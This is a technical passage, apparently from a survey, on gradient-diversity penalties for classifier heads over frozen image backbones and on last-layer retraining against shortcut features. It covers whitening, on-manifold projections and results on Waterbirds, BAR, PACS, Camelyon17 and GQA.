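The penalty on features pushes g₁ᵀg₂ towards zero instead. The two conditions coincide only if J Jᵀ acts like a multiple of the identity matrix on the two gradients. Each entry of J Jᵀ is the dot product of two features' pixel gradients. For J Jᵀ to be a multiple of the identity, every feature would have to respond to a different pattern of pixels with equal strength, which ordinary pretraining does not enforce.

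A backbone might have two features that respond to nearly the same pixels, so that J Jᵀ has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Suppose head 1 uses only the first feature and head 2 only the second, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between their feature gradients is 0, so the frozen-feature penalty is zero. Their input gradients each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9, so the cosine between them is 0.9, which makes the heads close to duplicates by the original standard.

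The feature penalty can also be large when the input gradients are already orthogonal. If head 2 has weights (−0.9, 1), the product g₁ᵀ J Jᵀ g₂ is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so the input gradients are orthogonal. But the cosine between the feature gradients is −0.67, so a squared-cosine penalty on features would be 0.45. Training would then push the heads away from weights that already make them differ in pixel space.

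J changes from image to image, so no single correction to the features makes the two penalties agree on every image. The pixel version is also not always the better guide, because it rewards scores that respond independently to random pixel noise, and the differences between birds are not random noise.

### Correlated features and whitening

A more useful question is whether the two scores vary together from one real photograph to the next. For linear heads, the answer depends on the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how far pairs of features rise and fall together. Here Σ is the covariance among images with the same label. The covariance of two heads' scores is w₁ᵀ Σ w₂, and their correlation is

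w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ × w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

This has the same form as the pixel-space formula, with Σ in place of J Jᵀ. If Σ also has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the scores of heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 0.9, although the heads' weights are orthogonal.

Whitening repairs this. It replaces the features with new combinations that each have variance 1 and no correlation with one another. In the example, after subtraction of the averages, the new features are

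z₁ = (h₁ + h₂) / √3.8 and z₂ = (h₁ − h₂) / √0.2

The head that reads h₁ has weights (0.975, 0.224) on the new features, and the head that reads h₂ has weights (0.975, −0.224). Their dot product is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the penalty now equals the correlation of the scores. Training can reduce the penalty by making one head read z₁, the part the two features share, and the other read z₂, the difference between them.

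Whitening also removes the effect of scale. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the backbone's second feature were ten times as large, heads with the same scores would have weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the cosine would be 0.98. Ross and colleagues recommend standardising each feature, which means dividing it by its standard deviation. This fixes the scale but leaves correlations in place. It would change nothing in the two-feature example, where both variances are already 1. Multiplying gradients by features has the same limit, because it weights each channel by its size and does not account for overlap between channels.

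The covariance has to be computed over images with the same label because accurate heads necessarily predict the same labels. Suppose each head's score averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Those averages alone contribute +1 to the covariance over the full training set. Bringing the total to zero would require a covariance of −1 within each class, and a penalty that pushed for this would work against the prediction loss.

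Whitening also magnifies directions in which the features hardly vary. It multiplies a combination of features with a variance of 0.0001 by 100. With 2,048 features and only a few thousand images, many such combinations are mostly noise. Trinh and colleagues avoid dividing by small variances. Their repulsion term depends on (s₁ − s₂)ᵀ C (s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are two gradients scaled to length one and C is the covariance of the training inputs. Multiplying this out gives a term −2 s₁ᵀ C s₂, the same kind of product as above, and directions with little variance contribute almost nothing to it.

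### Why the backbone has to stay frozen

Keeping the backbone fixed saves compute and also avoids a problem that could defeat the penalty. The training objective in the 2021 paper by Teney and colleagues formally covers the weights of both the backbone and the heads. But in 2022, Teney and colleagues wrote that training a shared backbone on the penalty is not possible, because the backbone could spread redundant features over several channels and satisfy the penalty with no gain in diversity.

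In the bird example, suppose the backbone outputs background in channel 1 and shape in channel 2, and both heads start out reading channel 1. The penalty is meant to make head 2 switch to channel 2 and use shape. But a trainable backbone can instead put background in both channels. Head 1 then has weights (1, 0) and head 2 has weights (0, 1), so their feature gradients are at right angles and the penalty is zero, even though both heads compute the same score for every image.

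With linear heads, the prediction loss pushes the backbone to do this. The penalty depends only on the heads' weights, so it gives the backbone no gradient. Once the penalty holds head 2 at (0, 1), the backbone can lower the loss by making channel 2 predictive, and background is the easiest predictive feature to put there. The backbone could even output each head's score in its own channel, which would make any two heads orthogonal, no matter how similar their scores are.

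The dot-product version can also be lowered without changing any score. If the backbone multiplies all its features by 10 and the heads divide their weights by 10, the penalty falls by a factor of 100. This rescaling doesn't affect the squared cosine, but duplicated channels can still lower it.

A penalty on input gradients would detect duplicate channels, because when two channels are identical, all four entries of J Jᵀ are equal and the cosine between the heads' input gradients is 1. But computing that penalty requires double backpropagation through the whole backbone, which freezing the features was meant to avoid.

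Ordinary training can produce duplicated channels. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten ones from fives on coloured backgrounds. Of the 32 features in its last layer, 26 had a correlation above 90% with colour and only 4 with shape. If this network were used as a frozen backbone, 26 heads could each read a different colour channel and all have orthogonal gradients. Freezing prevents new copies but keeps those from pretraining, which is another argument for whitening.

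Addepalli and colleagues faced a similar risk with their own method, which trains a network so that a second model can reconstruct its features from its output scores. A backbone can meet that condition by repeating one simple feature. They therefore trained the linear head first, then froze it and fine-tuned the backbone. That order would not help a diversity penalty, because the penalty is constant once the linear heads are fixed.

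Fine-tuning the backbone beforehand on the prediction loss alone does not cause this kind of harm. For a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Teney and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 this way, then froze it and trained 64 penalised heads on its features.

### Directions that never vary in real images

Even without duplicated channels, a large feature space leaves much room for false diversity because real images occupy only a small part of it, called the data manifold. For microscope slides, Teney and colleagues estimated that a backbone's 1,024 features varied in only about 12 independent ways. Thirteen principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, accounted for 95% of the variance. In a task of answering questions about photographs, 168 components accounted for 85% of the variance in 2,048 features.

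Let n be a direction along which real images do not vary. Adding n to a head's weights changes its gradient but shifts every real image's score by the same constant, which the head's constant term can cancel. Let u be a useful direction, such as one that detects water, with u and n perpendicular and of length 1. Two heads with weights u + n and u − n have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty treats them as fully diverse, even though they score every real image identically once their constant terms cancel the shifts.

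The trick also works for M copies of the same head, which can be made mutually orthogonal if there are M − 1 spare directions to add. With 12 of 1,024 directions in use, that allows 1,013 identical heads. In 2,048 dimensions, two random weight vectors typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the penalty is close to zero before training begins. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that, without a further constraint, the models may differ only in directions outside the data and behave alike on real images. This may be what happened in the question-answering task, where Teney and colleagues found that the diversity penalty alone was not enough and attributed this to the size of the 2,048-dimensional space.

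Their remedy is the on-manifold constraint, the second penalty that rescued the collage experiments. It uses unlabelled images to learn a projection, proj, which keeps the part of a gradient that lies along the data and discards the rest. It then adds a term for each head:

‖gᵢ − proj(gᵢ)‖²

This term is zero when a head responds only to changes that occur in real images. It equals 1 for each of the heads u + n and u − n, so training shrinks n. As n shrinks, the dot product rises towards 1, and the diversity penalty starts to push the heads apart along directions in which real images vary.

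The simplest projection is proj(g) = U Uᵀ g, where the columns of U are the top principal components. For data that lie on a curved surface, Teney and colleagues instead train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, and pass the gradient through it.

Ross and colleagues had proposed a stricter version, which projects the gradients first and computes the penalty only on the projections. They tested it on points on a curved surface in three-dimensional space. The ordinary penalty produced two classifiers with almost the same boundaries on the surface, but projecting the gradients onto the surface made the boundaries as different as possible. In early experiments, Teney and colleagues could not get strict projection to train with multi-layer heads, so they adopted the softer term. Strict projection did work with linear heads, and it left one fewer setting to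 tune.

For linear heads, all these versions use a product of the form w₁ᵀ A w₂, each with a different matrix A. The last column shows the result of each version for the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the earlier example, where the off-diagonal entries of both J Jᵀ and Σ are 0.9.

| Version of the penalty | Matrix A | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feature gradients | identity | 0 |
| Gradient times feature | diagonal, squared feature values | 0 |
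| Input gradients | J Jᵀ | 0.9 |
| Whitened features | Σ | 0.9 |
| Projection onto the top principal component | U Uᵀ | 1.0 |

The projection gives 1.0 because the top component, h₁ + h₂, carries 95% of the variance, and the two heads differ only in the 5% that the projection discards. That result is right if the discarded part is noise, but wrong if it is what separates shape from background.

The main weakness of the on-manifold constraint for shortcut learning appears when shape and background agree on every training image. Their difference then never varies, so a projection learned from those images removes it. A head that uses shape and a head that uses background project onto the same vector, and the penalty treats them as copies of each other, although these are the two heads it should produce. The unlabelled images therefore need to include some in which the two features disagree,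 such as waterbirds on land. Teney and colleagues recommend unlabelled images of the kind expected after the shift, or a broad collection of natural photographs. A projection with too few components can also remove a core feature that has little variance. For the question-answering task, Teney and colleagues used 168 components because that number gave the best results.

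## What have gradient penalties on frozen features achieved?

With the penalty, the best head gained one or two points on two sets of photographs, about seven points on average on tumour slides, and about four points on questions with unusual answers. These experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and nearly all the figures are upper bounds because they use oracle selection. The tumour result matters most because it shows that a frozen backbone can hold useful information that an ordinary head does not use.

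### Actions and art styles

Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) is a set of photographs of people doing six activities. Each activity appears in one kind of place in the training photographs, such as rock walls for climbing, and in a different kind in the test photographs, such as ice. In 2021, Teney and colleagues trained 64 heads to recognize the activities from frozen ResNet-50 features, using the gradient-times-feature penalty, and repeated each experiment five times.

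| Accuracy (%) on BAR, 64 heads | Average head | All heads combined | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Penalty on the length of each head's gradient | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Penalty on the size of each head's scores | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Diversity penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

The best head's gain of 2.2 points does not come from having more heads to pick from, because the unpenalised set is the same size. The gain is still small, at about 14 of the roughly 650 test photographs. Two penalties that ignore diversity also did as well on the best head. Penalising the dot product shrinks gradients as well as turning them apart, so some of its gain may have the same cause as theirs. Its only visible lead over them is 0.9 points in the combined score.

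The average head also improved, which is surprising because diversifying the heads should produce worse ones as well as better ones. Teney and colleagues explain that ordinary training already produces predictors at the simplest end of the possible range, so any change makes them more complex, and more complex predictors happen to do better on BAR. They warn against expecting this on other tasks.

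Carefully tuning the ordinary head helped more than any penalty. The paper that introduced BAR reported 51.9% for ordinary training and 63.0% for its debiasing method. Teney and colleagues got 62.0% without debiasing, using a well-tuned head with two hidden layers.

Results were similar on PACS, which contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object. The usual test trains on three styles and measures accuracy on the fourth. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the three training styles, froze it, and trained 64 heads on its features. An unpenalised head averaged 82.0% over the four tests, close to the 82.4% of the best published method they compared against. The penalty raised the best head's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved most on cartoons, from 78.7% to 81.1%, and stayed at 96.2% on photographs.

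A best-of-64 score can rise by luck, so Teney and colleagues took the heads that did best on art paintings and used them to detect horses and people in VLCS, a separate collection of photographs. The best penalised head had an area under the curve of 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best unpenalised head and 76.3% for the best head from any rival penalty. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector ranks a random picture of a horse, say, above a random picture without one. This is better evidence than the PACS score because the VLCS images played no part in choosing the heads, but it is a single comparison on two classes.

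### Tumour slides

In Camelyon17, models predict whether a small patch of a microscope slide contains tumour tissue. The test slides come from a hospital not represented in the training set. The benchmark's creators had trained ten copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, changing only the random seed. They trained each copy from scratch on the tumour task, without pretraining on a large general collection of images. In 2022, Teney and colleagues froze these networks and trained 12 linear heads on each one's 1,024 features.

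On the first backbone, an ordinary linear head scored 68.4% at the new hospital, and the best of 12 penalised heads scored 74.6%. With the strict projection form of the on-manifold constraint, the best head reached 81.6%. The score rose to 82.5% after each head was retrained on only the features it relied on most and a new head was then trained on the features that the best heads used.

The backbone stayed the same throughout, so its features could support a head 14 points better than the one ordinary training found. Ordinary training's accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points across random seeds, because a linear head's loss has a single minimum and every run ends near it. A user who saw such consistent scores might reasonably have concluded that the backbone was the problem.

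Teney and colleagues also ran the experiment on the other nine backbones, and 14 points was near the top of the range.

| Heads trained with | Accuracy (%) on the first backbone | Average gain over ten backbones (points) | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68.4 | – | – |
| Orthogonality penalty | 74.6 | +2.6 | −1.5 to +6.2 |
| Orthogonality after projection | 81.6 | +6.0 | +0.1 to +13.2 |
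| The same, with retraining and merging of heads | 82.5 | +6.8 | +0.9 to +15.1 |

The choice of backbone mattered more than the penalty. Ordinary heads scored from 60.2% to 78.5% depending on which of the ten networks they used, and the weakest backbone reached only 63.7% even with the full method. Choosing the backbone on test data could have gained ten points without any penalty, by switching from the first network to the sixth.

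The ordinary heads are also an easy baseline to beat. They are nearly identical, so the best of 12 is hardly better than any one of them, and any method that scatters heads without hurting their training accuracy would tend to raise the maximum. The penalty scattered them, and some scored below the ordinary head. The projection more than doubled the average gain with the same number of heads, which suggests that the direction of the scatter matters as well as its size. A control with randomly scattered heads would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

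### Questions about photographs

Teney and colleagues also tried the method on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. They kept only the yes/no questions and trained up to 16 small networks, each combining a question with frozen features from an object detector. With the penalty and the on-manifold constraint, the accuracy of the best of 16 rose from 68.6% to 69.3% on the ordinary validation questions, and from 67.3% to 71.5% on questions whose correct answer is rare for their type, where guessing the common answer fails.

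The networks also differed more in which parts of the picture they relied on. Teney and colleagues ranked the regions by how much each contributed to an answer and compared the rankings between networks. With three networks, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.68 to 0.59.

The gain on rare answers disappeared on the full dataset, which includes open questions such as what a bench is standing on. With three networks, the best score on rare answers was 35.6% without the penalty and at most 35.2% with it, although the best score on the ordinary validation questions rose by about a point. Networks can evidently use different regions and still make about as many mistakes.

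### Choosing the head

In the BAR experiments, Teney and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on test accuracy, reporting that they found no other reliable way to do it. They tuned every competing penalty the same way, so the comparison between penalties is fair, but all the scores are optimistic. On PACS they also used test accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning the backbone, which inflates the scores of both the penalised and unpenalised heads.

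They defend oracle selection as an upper bound for any selection method, existing or future. They answer the complaint that this is unfair to methods that train a single model by arguing that those methods were also selected, because papers that failed to improve test accuracy did not get published. They cite a review by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that methods for handling new visual styles lost their advantage without heavy tuning and early stopping on the test style.

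That reply is reasonable for comparisons between papers, but it leaves open how close a real user would get to the upper bound. The Camelyon17 check is more useful for that question. In that check, accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) tracked accuracy on the full test set. Even with 1,000 images, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is small enough to tell an 82% head from a 68% one but too large to rank the top few.

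On Camelyon17, the labels used to select a head also have to come from the test hospital. The validation hospital is absent from training too, but the head that performed best there was typically not the best at the test hospital. Teney and colleagues concede that selecting a head without test-hospital labels remains an unsolved problem on this dataset.

### Combining directions instead of picking one

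Someone who has labelled images from the new conditions can use them to train a head, not only to pick one. Project and Probe does this when it fits its final layer, which combines d orthogonal directions, to a small number M of target labels. Chen and colleagues bound how much worse the result is than the best possible linear head. Without constants and a smaller term, the bound is

extra error ≲ ‖(I − Π_d) w*‖ + √(d/M)

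Here w* is the best linear head for the new conditions, and Π_d keeps the part of it that lies along the d directions. The first term measures the part of w* that the directions miss, and the second is the error from estimating d weights from M examples. With 64 target labels, using four directions instead of all 1,024 reduces the second term from 4 to 0.25. This helps if the four directions cover most of w*, so they need to be both predictive and different from one another.

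The experiments fit this account. Chen and colleagues used features from CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. On Waterbirds, a single direction worked best when the background matched the bird, but more directions helped when it didn't. The method's earliest directions were closer to a background detector than to a bird detector, but a small set of them covered both.

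The benefit was largest when labels were scarcest. On Living17, which has 17 kinds of animal and tests on subtypes missing from training, the method reached 91.2% accuracy with one labelled image per class, against 87.1% for a linear head trained on the same images. With five images per class, the method and random directions both reached 99.2%, against 98.8% for the linear head. On satellite photographs of Africa, with 62 classes, the method reached 28.7% with two labels per class, against 24.0% for the linear head. The method needs more labels than these counts suggest, because Chen and colleagues used further labelled target images to choose the number of directions and the training settings for every method.

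Chen and colleagues also ran the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues on the same CLIP features, the most modern backbone on which the penalty has been tested so far. The penalty performed well on mild shifts. On severe ones, such as birds on the wrong background or collages in which only the garment or the vehicle matches the label, its performance levelled off below that of Project and Probe as the number of target labels increased. They attribute the difference to Project and Probe's exact orthogonality, which a penalty only encourages. When they removed the orthogonality constraint from their own method, it often learned only shortcut features. The experiment therefore supports diversity among heads, but it is evidence against using the gradient penalty to achieve it.

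### Newer backbones

There appear to be no results from 2025 or 2026 for gradient diversity penalties on heads over current backbones. The nearest recent result is in *VICAL* (2026), which deals with datasets where some classes have very few images. There, a term that diversified several classifiers' predictions, rather than their gradients, lowered their combined accuracy.

A similarly named method from 2025 is easy to mistake for a sequel to Project and Probe. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, use projection for almost the opposite purpose. They want a head that relies on the shortcut, so that its mistakes reveal which training images break it. The method has three steps:

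1. Take CLIP's text embeddings of the class names, remove those directions from the image features, and train a linear head on what remains. With much of the information about the bird gone, the head leans on the background.
2. Split each class into the images this head gets right and the images it gets wrong. Train a new linear head on the full features to predict these groups, with a correction for how common each group is.
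3. Add up the weights of the groups within each class to get one final head.

This produces a single head, so there is no need to choose among many, but it depends on the shortcut failing for some training images. If the background always matched the bird, the first head's mistakes would not identify a useful group.

Zhu and colleagues included BAR in their tests, which gives a rough idea of how newer features perform on the old benchmark. With the frozen CLIP version of ResNet-50, an ordinary linear head had a worst-group accuracy of 54.9%, and their method raised it to 76.8%. With CLIP's much larger ViT-L/14, the ordinary head reached 89.0% and their method 91.5%. These figures are not comparable with the 67.1% from 2021, because Zhu and colleagues moved 5% of the test images into the training set. Within their experiment, the larger backbone raised the ordinary head's accuracy by 34 points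 and reduced the method's gain from about 22 points to 2.5.

Waterbirds remained difficult for an ordinary linear head on frozen ViT-L/14 features. The head averaged 97.6% accuracy but scored only 65.9% on its worst group, so it was still relying on the background. With the same features, the method of Zhu and colleagues reached 87.2% worst-group accuracy.

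## Do pretrained networks already contain the features a task needs?

Pretrained networks usually already contain the features needed for the standard image benchmarks. Refitting only the last linear layer of an ordinary network, on a small set of images where the shortcut fails, raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 75% to 93%. This matches methods that retrain the whole network and is the main reason to doubt the need to train diverse backbones. But the refit requires labelled images where the shortcut fails, and someone with enough of them does not need a diverse set of heads either.

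### What "contains a feature" means

A claim that a backbone contains a feature means little unless it specifies the kind of head used to decode it and the number of labelled examples used to train that head. In the loosest sense, every network contains every feature because the image does, and a large enough head could learn to recognise a bird's bill from raw pixels. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the general rule that later layers cannot add information that earlier layers lacked, so whatever a head can decode from a late layer, some head could also decode from an earlier one.

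Researchers use probes to test whether a pretrained network already contains a feature. They freeze the network, take its activations h at some layer, and train a small classifier on them to predict a property of interest. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). It computes g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and g turns scores into probabilities. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the property is linearly decodable from h.

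A feature can also be linearly decodable only with many labels. It may lie along a direction with little variance, so that a probe trained on twenty examples fits noise while one trained on twenty thousand finds the feature. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a measure by Voita and Titov that reflects this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. Marty and colleagues used the same idea of description length to predict when a network switches features. The sooner a probe learns to predict the remaining labels, the shorter the message. Plotting the probe's accuracy against the number of labels gives similar information.

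Some features need a nonlinear head. Suppose a backbone outputs two numbers, each +1 or −1 with all four combinations equally common, and an image shows a waterbird when the two numbers agree. No linear head can classify more than three quarters of the images correctly, but a head that multiplies the numbers can classify all of them correctly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes in several languages.

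Success with a nonlinear probe is harder to interpret, because a larger probe needs more data and, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns, may learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang's control is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those as on the real labels, it is memorising. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applied this control to language models, in ten cases where the model's own output layer could not read the answer from its middle layers. A two-layer probe recovered the answer in five of them, and every decoder failed in the other five. The control also showed that six apparent successes were false.

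*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. This matters a great deal to someone explaining the network's behaviour, but less to someone about to replace its head, who needs to know whether the kind of head they can train will learn to use the feature from the labels they have.

### Last-layer retraining

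Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned the linear probe into a repair method, which they named deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train the network on all the training images in the ordinary way.
2. Take labelled images held out from training and sort them into groups by label and shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land. Keep the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
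3. Discard the network's last layer and compute the frozen features of these balanced images.
4. Fit a new linear layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned it on half of the held-out images, then refitted on all of them.

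They compared the method with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst, so it needs a group label for every training image. Besides Waterbirds, they tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of the training images, so a network can use being male as a shortcut for predicting that someone isn't blond. Both backbones were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

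| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

The average falls because it weights the groups by how common they are in training, where the shortcut is nearly always right.

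The backbone had evidently learned to recognise birds even though its original head relied on the background. Another experiment shows this without fitting a new head. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every image. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

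That network had started from ImageNet weights, so it may already have learned features for birds. To rule this out, they trained small networks from scratch on collages like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a harder picture. When the digit predicted every training label, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new linear head fitted to balanced images could still classify the lower picture when it was another digit or a garment, but not when it was a car or truck, the hardest of the three kinds of picture.

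### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

Waterbirds is artificial, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested shortcuts that occur in ordinary photographs. They fitted a new head for nine broad object classes to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With a head trained on the original photographs, accuracy was 92% on objects cut out against black but 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Refitting the head on images with random backgrounds improved accuracy in both cases, and also when the backgrounds were paintings. Including original photographs in the refitting set preserved most of the accuracy on the original photographs.

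Reliance on texture was harder to correct. When a picture combines the outline of one object with the texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify it by texture. Shape bias is the percentage of such pictures that a network classifies by outline. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which a painting-style filter removes the original textures.

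| ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| Last layer refitted on stylised images | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| Last layer refitted on both sets | 30.6 | 74.5 |
| Whole network trained on both sets | 34.7 | 74.6 |
| Whole network trained on stylised images | 81.4 | 60.3 |

Refitting the head on both sets gave nearly as much shape bias as training the whole network on both, and it takes minutes on one GPU once the features are stored. But when the training images contained no useful texture, training a whole network gave a shape bias of 81.4%, while training only a new head gave 34.0%. The ImageNet features therefore lacked much of the shape information that a ResNet-50 can learn, or contained it in a form that a linear head could not use.

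### Does robust training give better features?

If ordinary training already produces good features, methods such as group DRO may succeed because they learn a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by training backbones in several ways and then refitting the last layer of each on the same kind of balanced data. Any remaining difference in performance had to come from the features.

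On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. Refitting the last layer brought the ordinary backbone to 91.1% and the group DRO backbone to 90.0%. Across six datasets of photographs, satellite images, chest X-rays and text, no robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the refit. The comparison favoured group DRO, because Izmailov and colleagues tuned its settings but not those of ordinary training. Refitting the last layer of the best group DRO networks did not improve them on most datasets, so their last layers were already close to optimal.

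Their comparison did not include backbones trained with a diversity penalty. They list diversity methods among those worth testing, and ask whether anything can greatly improve on the features that ordinary training produces for a given architecture.

The choice of starting network mattered far more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite and X-ray datasets. On every dataset except the X-rays, networks with higher accuracy on ordinary data also had higher worst-group accuracy after the refit, and convolutional networks and vision transformers showed the same trend. The best result on Waterbirds, 97.2%, came from ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 classes.

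### What pretraining supplied and what task training added

To separate the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning, Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the last layer of pretrained networks that had never trained on the task. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy this way, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning on the Waterbirds training images. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. Fine-tuning added almost nothing to the ConvNeXt, which is unsurprising because many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of how well a method learns features.

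Fine-tuning helped more on other datasets. On CelebA, the best network without fine-tuning reached 88.3%, and the best fine-tuned one reached 92.2%. On the satellite and X-ray images, which look little like ImageNet photographs, fine-tuning improved every network tested.

Results without pretraining support the same conclusion. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from random weights. Refitting its last layer raised accuracy on the minority groups only from 67.4% to 73.3%, nearly 20 points below the pretrained ResNet-50. The ResNet-18 is smaller and the details of the test differ, but the size of the gap suggests that a network doesn't learn much about birds from the Waterbirds photographs alone. So the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is evidence about ImageNet pretraining at least as much as about ordinary training under a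 shortcut.

### The argument against training diverse backbones

The argument from these results to the claim that training diverse backbones is unnecessary has three premises:

- **Presence:** the frozen features carry the core feature.
- **Reach:** a small head can read the core feature from them.
- **Choice:** something tells us which head to want.

If all three hold, a user can keep one pretrained backbone and train only heads.

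If a retrained last layer performs well, the network already contains the features the task needs, and a linear head can learn to use them from that many labels. If it performs poorly, the features may be missing, or they may be present but not usable by a linear head trained on that many labels.

The method does not test feature selection, because the balanced images already determine which feature the head uses. In the toy version of the bird problem, a linear head's score is w_s s + w_b b. When shape s equals background b on every training image, the score is (w_s + w_b)s, so the loss is the same whether the weight is on shape or background. In a balanced set, half of the images have b = −s, and their score is (w_s − w_b)s. Any head that weights background more than shape gets these images wrong, so the ordinary loss favors shape without a diversity penalty.

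Last-layer retraining shows that a good head exists and that training finds it when the labels favor it. It doesn't test whether diverse heads can find that head from images on which the shortcut still works, though the Camelyon17 experiments suggest they can.

These results therefore weaken the case for diverse heads as well as for diverse backbones. With enough labelled counterexamples, refitting one head is simpler. Diverse heads make the most sense when there are too few counterexamples to fit thousands of weights but enough to choose among a dozen heads. They also make sense when the choice relies on information other than labels, such as an expert's inspection of what each head responds to.

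### Where the improvement comes from

Some studies had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. If so, the method would need no outside information. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, the measurements of Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) did not support their initial hypothesis that training pulls the features of each class together around its largest group and that refitting on unseen images reverses this.

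They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and for the refit. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. A head refitted at a given balance did about as well as a whole network trained at that balance. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to hidden balancing. One earlier method balanced the classes and, on Waterbirds, used a validation set with more even groups than the training set. Another gave extra weight to images the original network got wrong, which are mostly counterexamples to the shortcut.

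In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) show on CelebA how strongly the head's training data affects worst-group accuracy. They froze ResNet-18 backbones trained with different methods and fitted new heads. With balanced data, worst-group accuracy was about 79% to 84% on every backbone. With the ordinary, unbalanced training set, the group DRO backbone fell from 86.3% with its original head to 40.7%, almost the same as a backbone from ordinary training. A probe on the group DRO backbone's features also predicted whether the person was male with 92.5% accuracy.

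Deng and colleagues partly prevented the relapse by changing the backbone. They added a penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. With this penalty and group DRO, a new head trained on the unbalanced data scored 64.1%, and the probe's accuracy fell to 72.2%. Training the backbone can therefore matter when no balanced data is available for the head. However, the penalty requires sex labels for the training images, and the results were mixed when they reused the backbones for a different task.

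A linear head can nearly ignore a feature that is plainly present, because ordinary regularised training favours directions in which the features vary a lot. For a given spread of scores, the penalty on a direction with variance λ is proportional to 1/λ. Duplicated features have the same effect, because the copies add up to one high-variance direction. Addepalli and colleagues worked out a case with two equally useful features, in which the backbone repeats one of them d times. The head that separates the classes by the widest margin then gives the repeated feature d times as much total weight as the other.

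Whitening the features first removes this preference. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) tested it on fine-tuned backbones without using group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also improved on CelebA, with similar gains on a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method. It did not improve significantly on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues explain that whitening works only if the shortcut is the high-variance feature, which negation words may not be. Whitening also doesn't help when the shortcut and the core feature agree on every training image.

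### When a linear head is not enough

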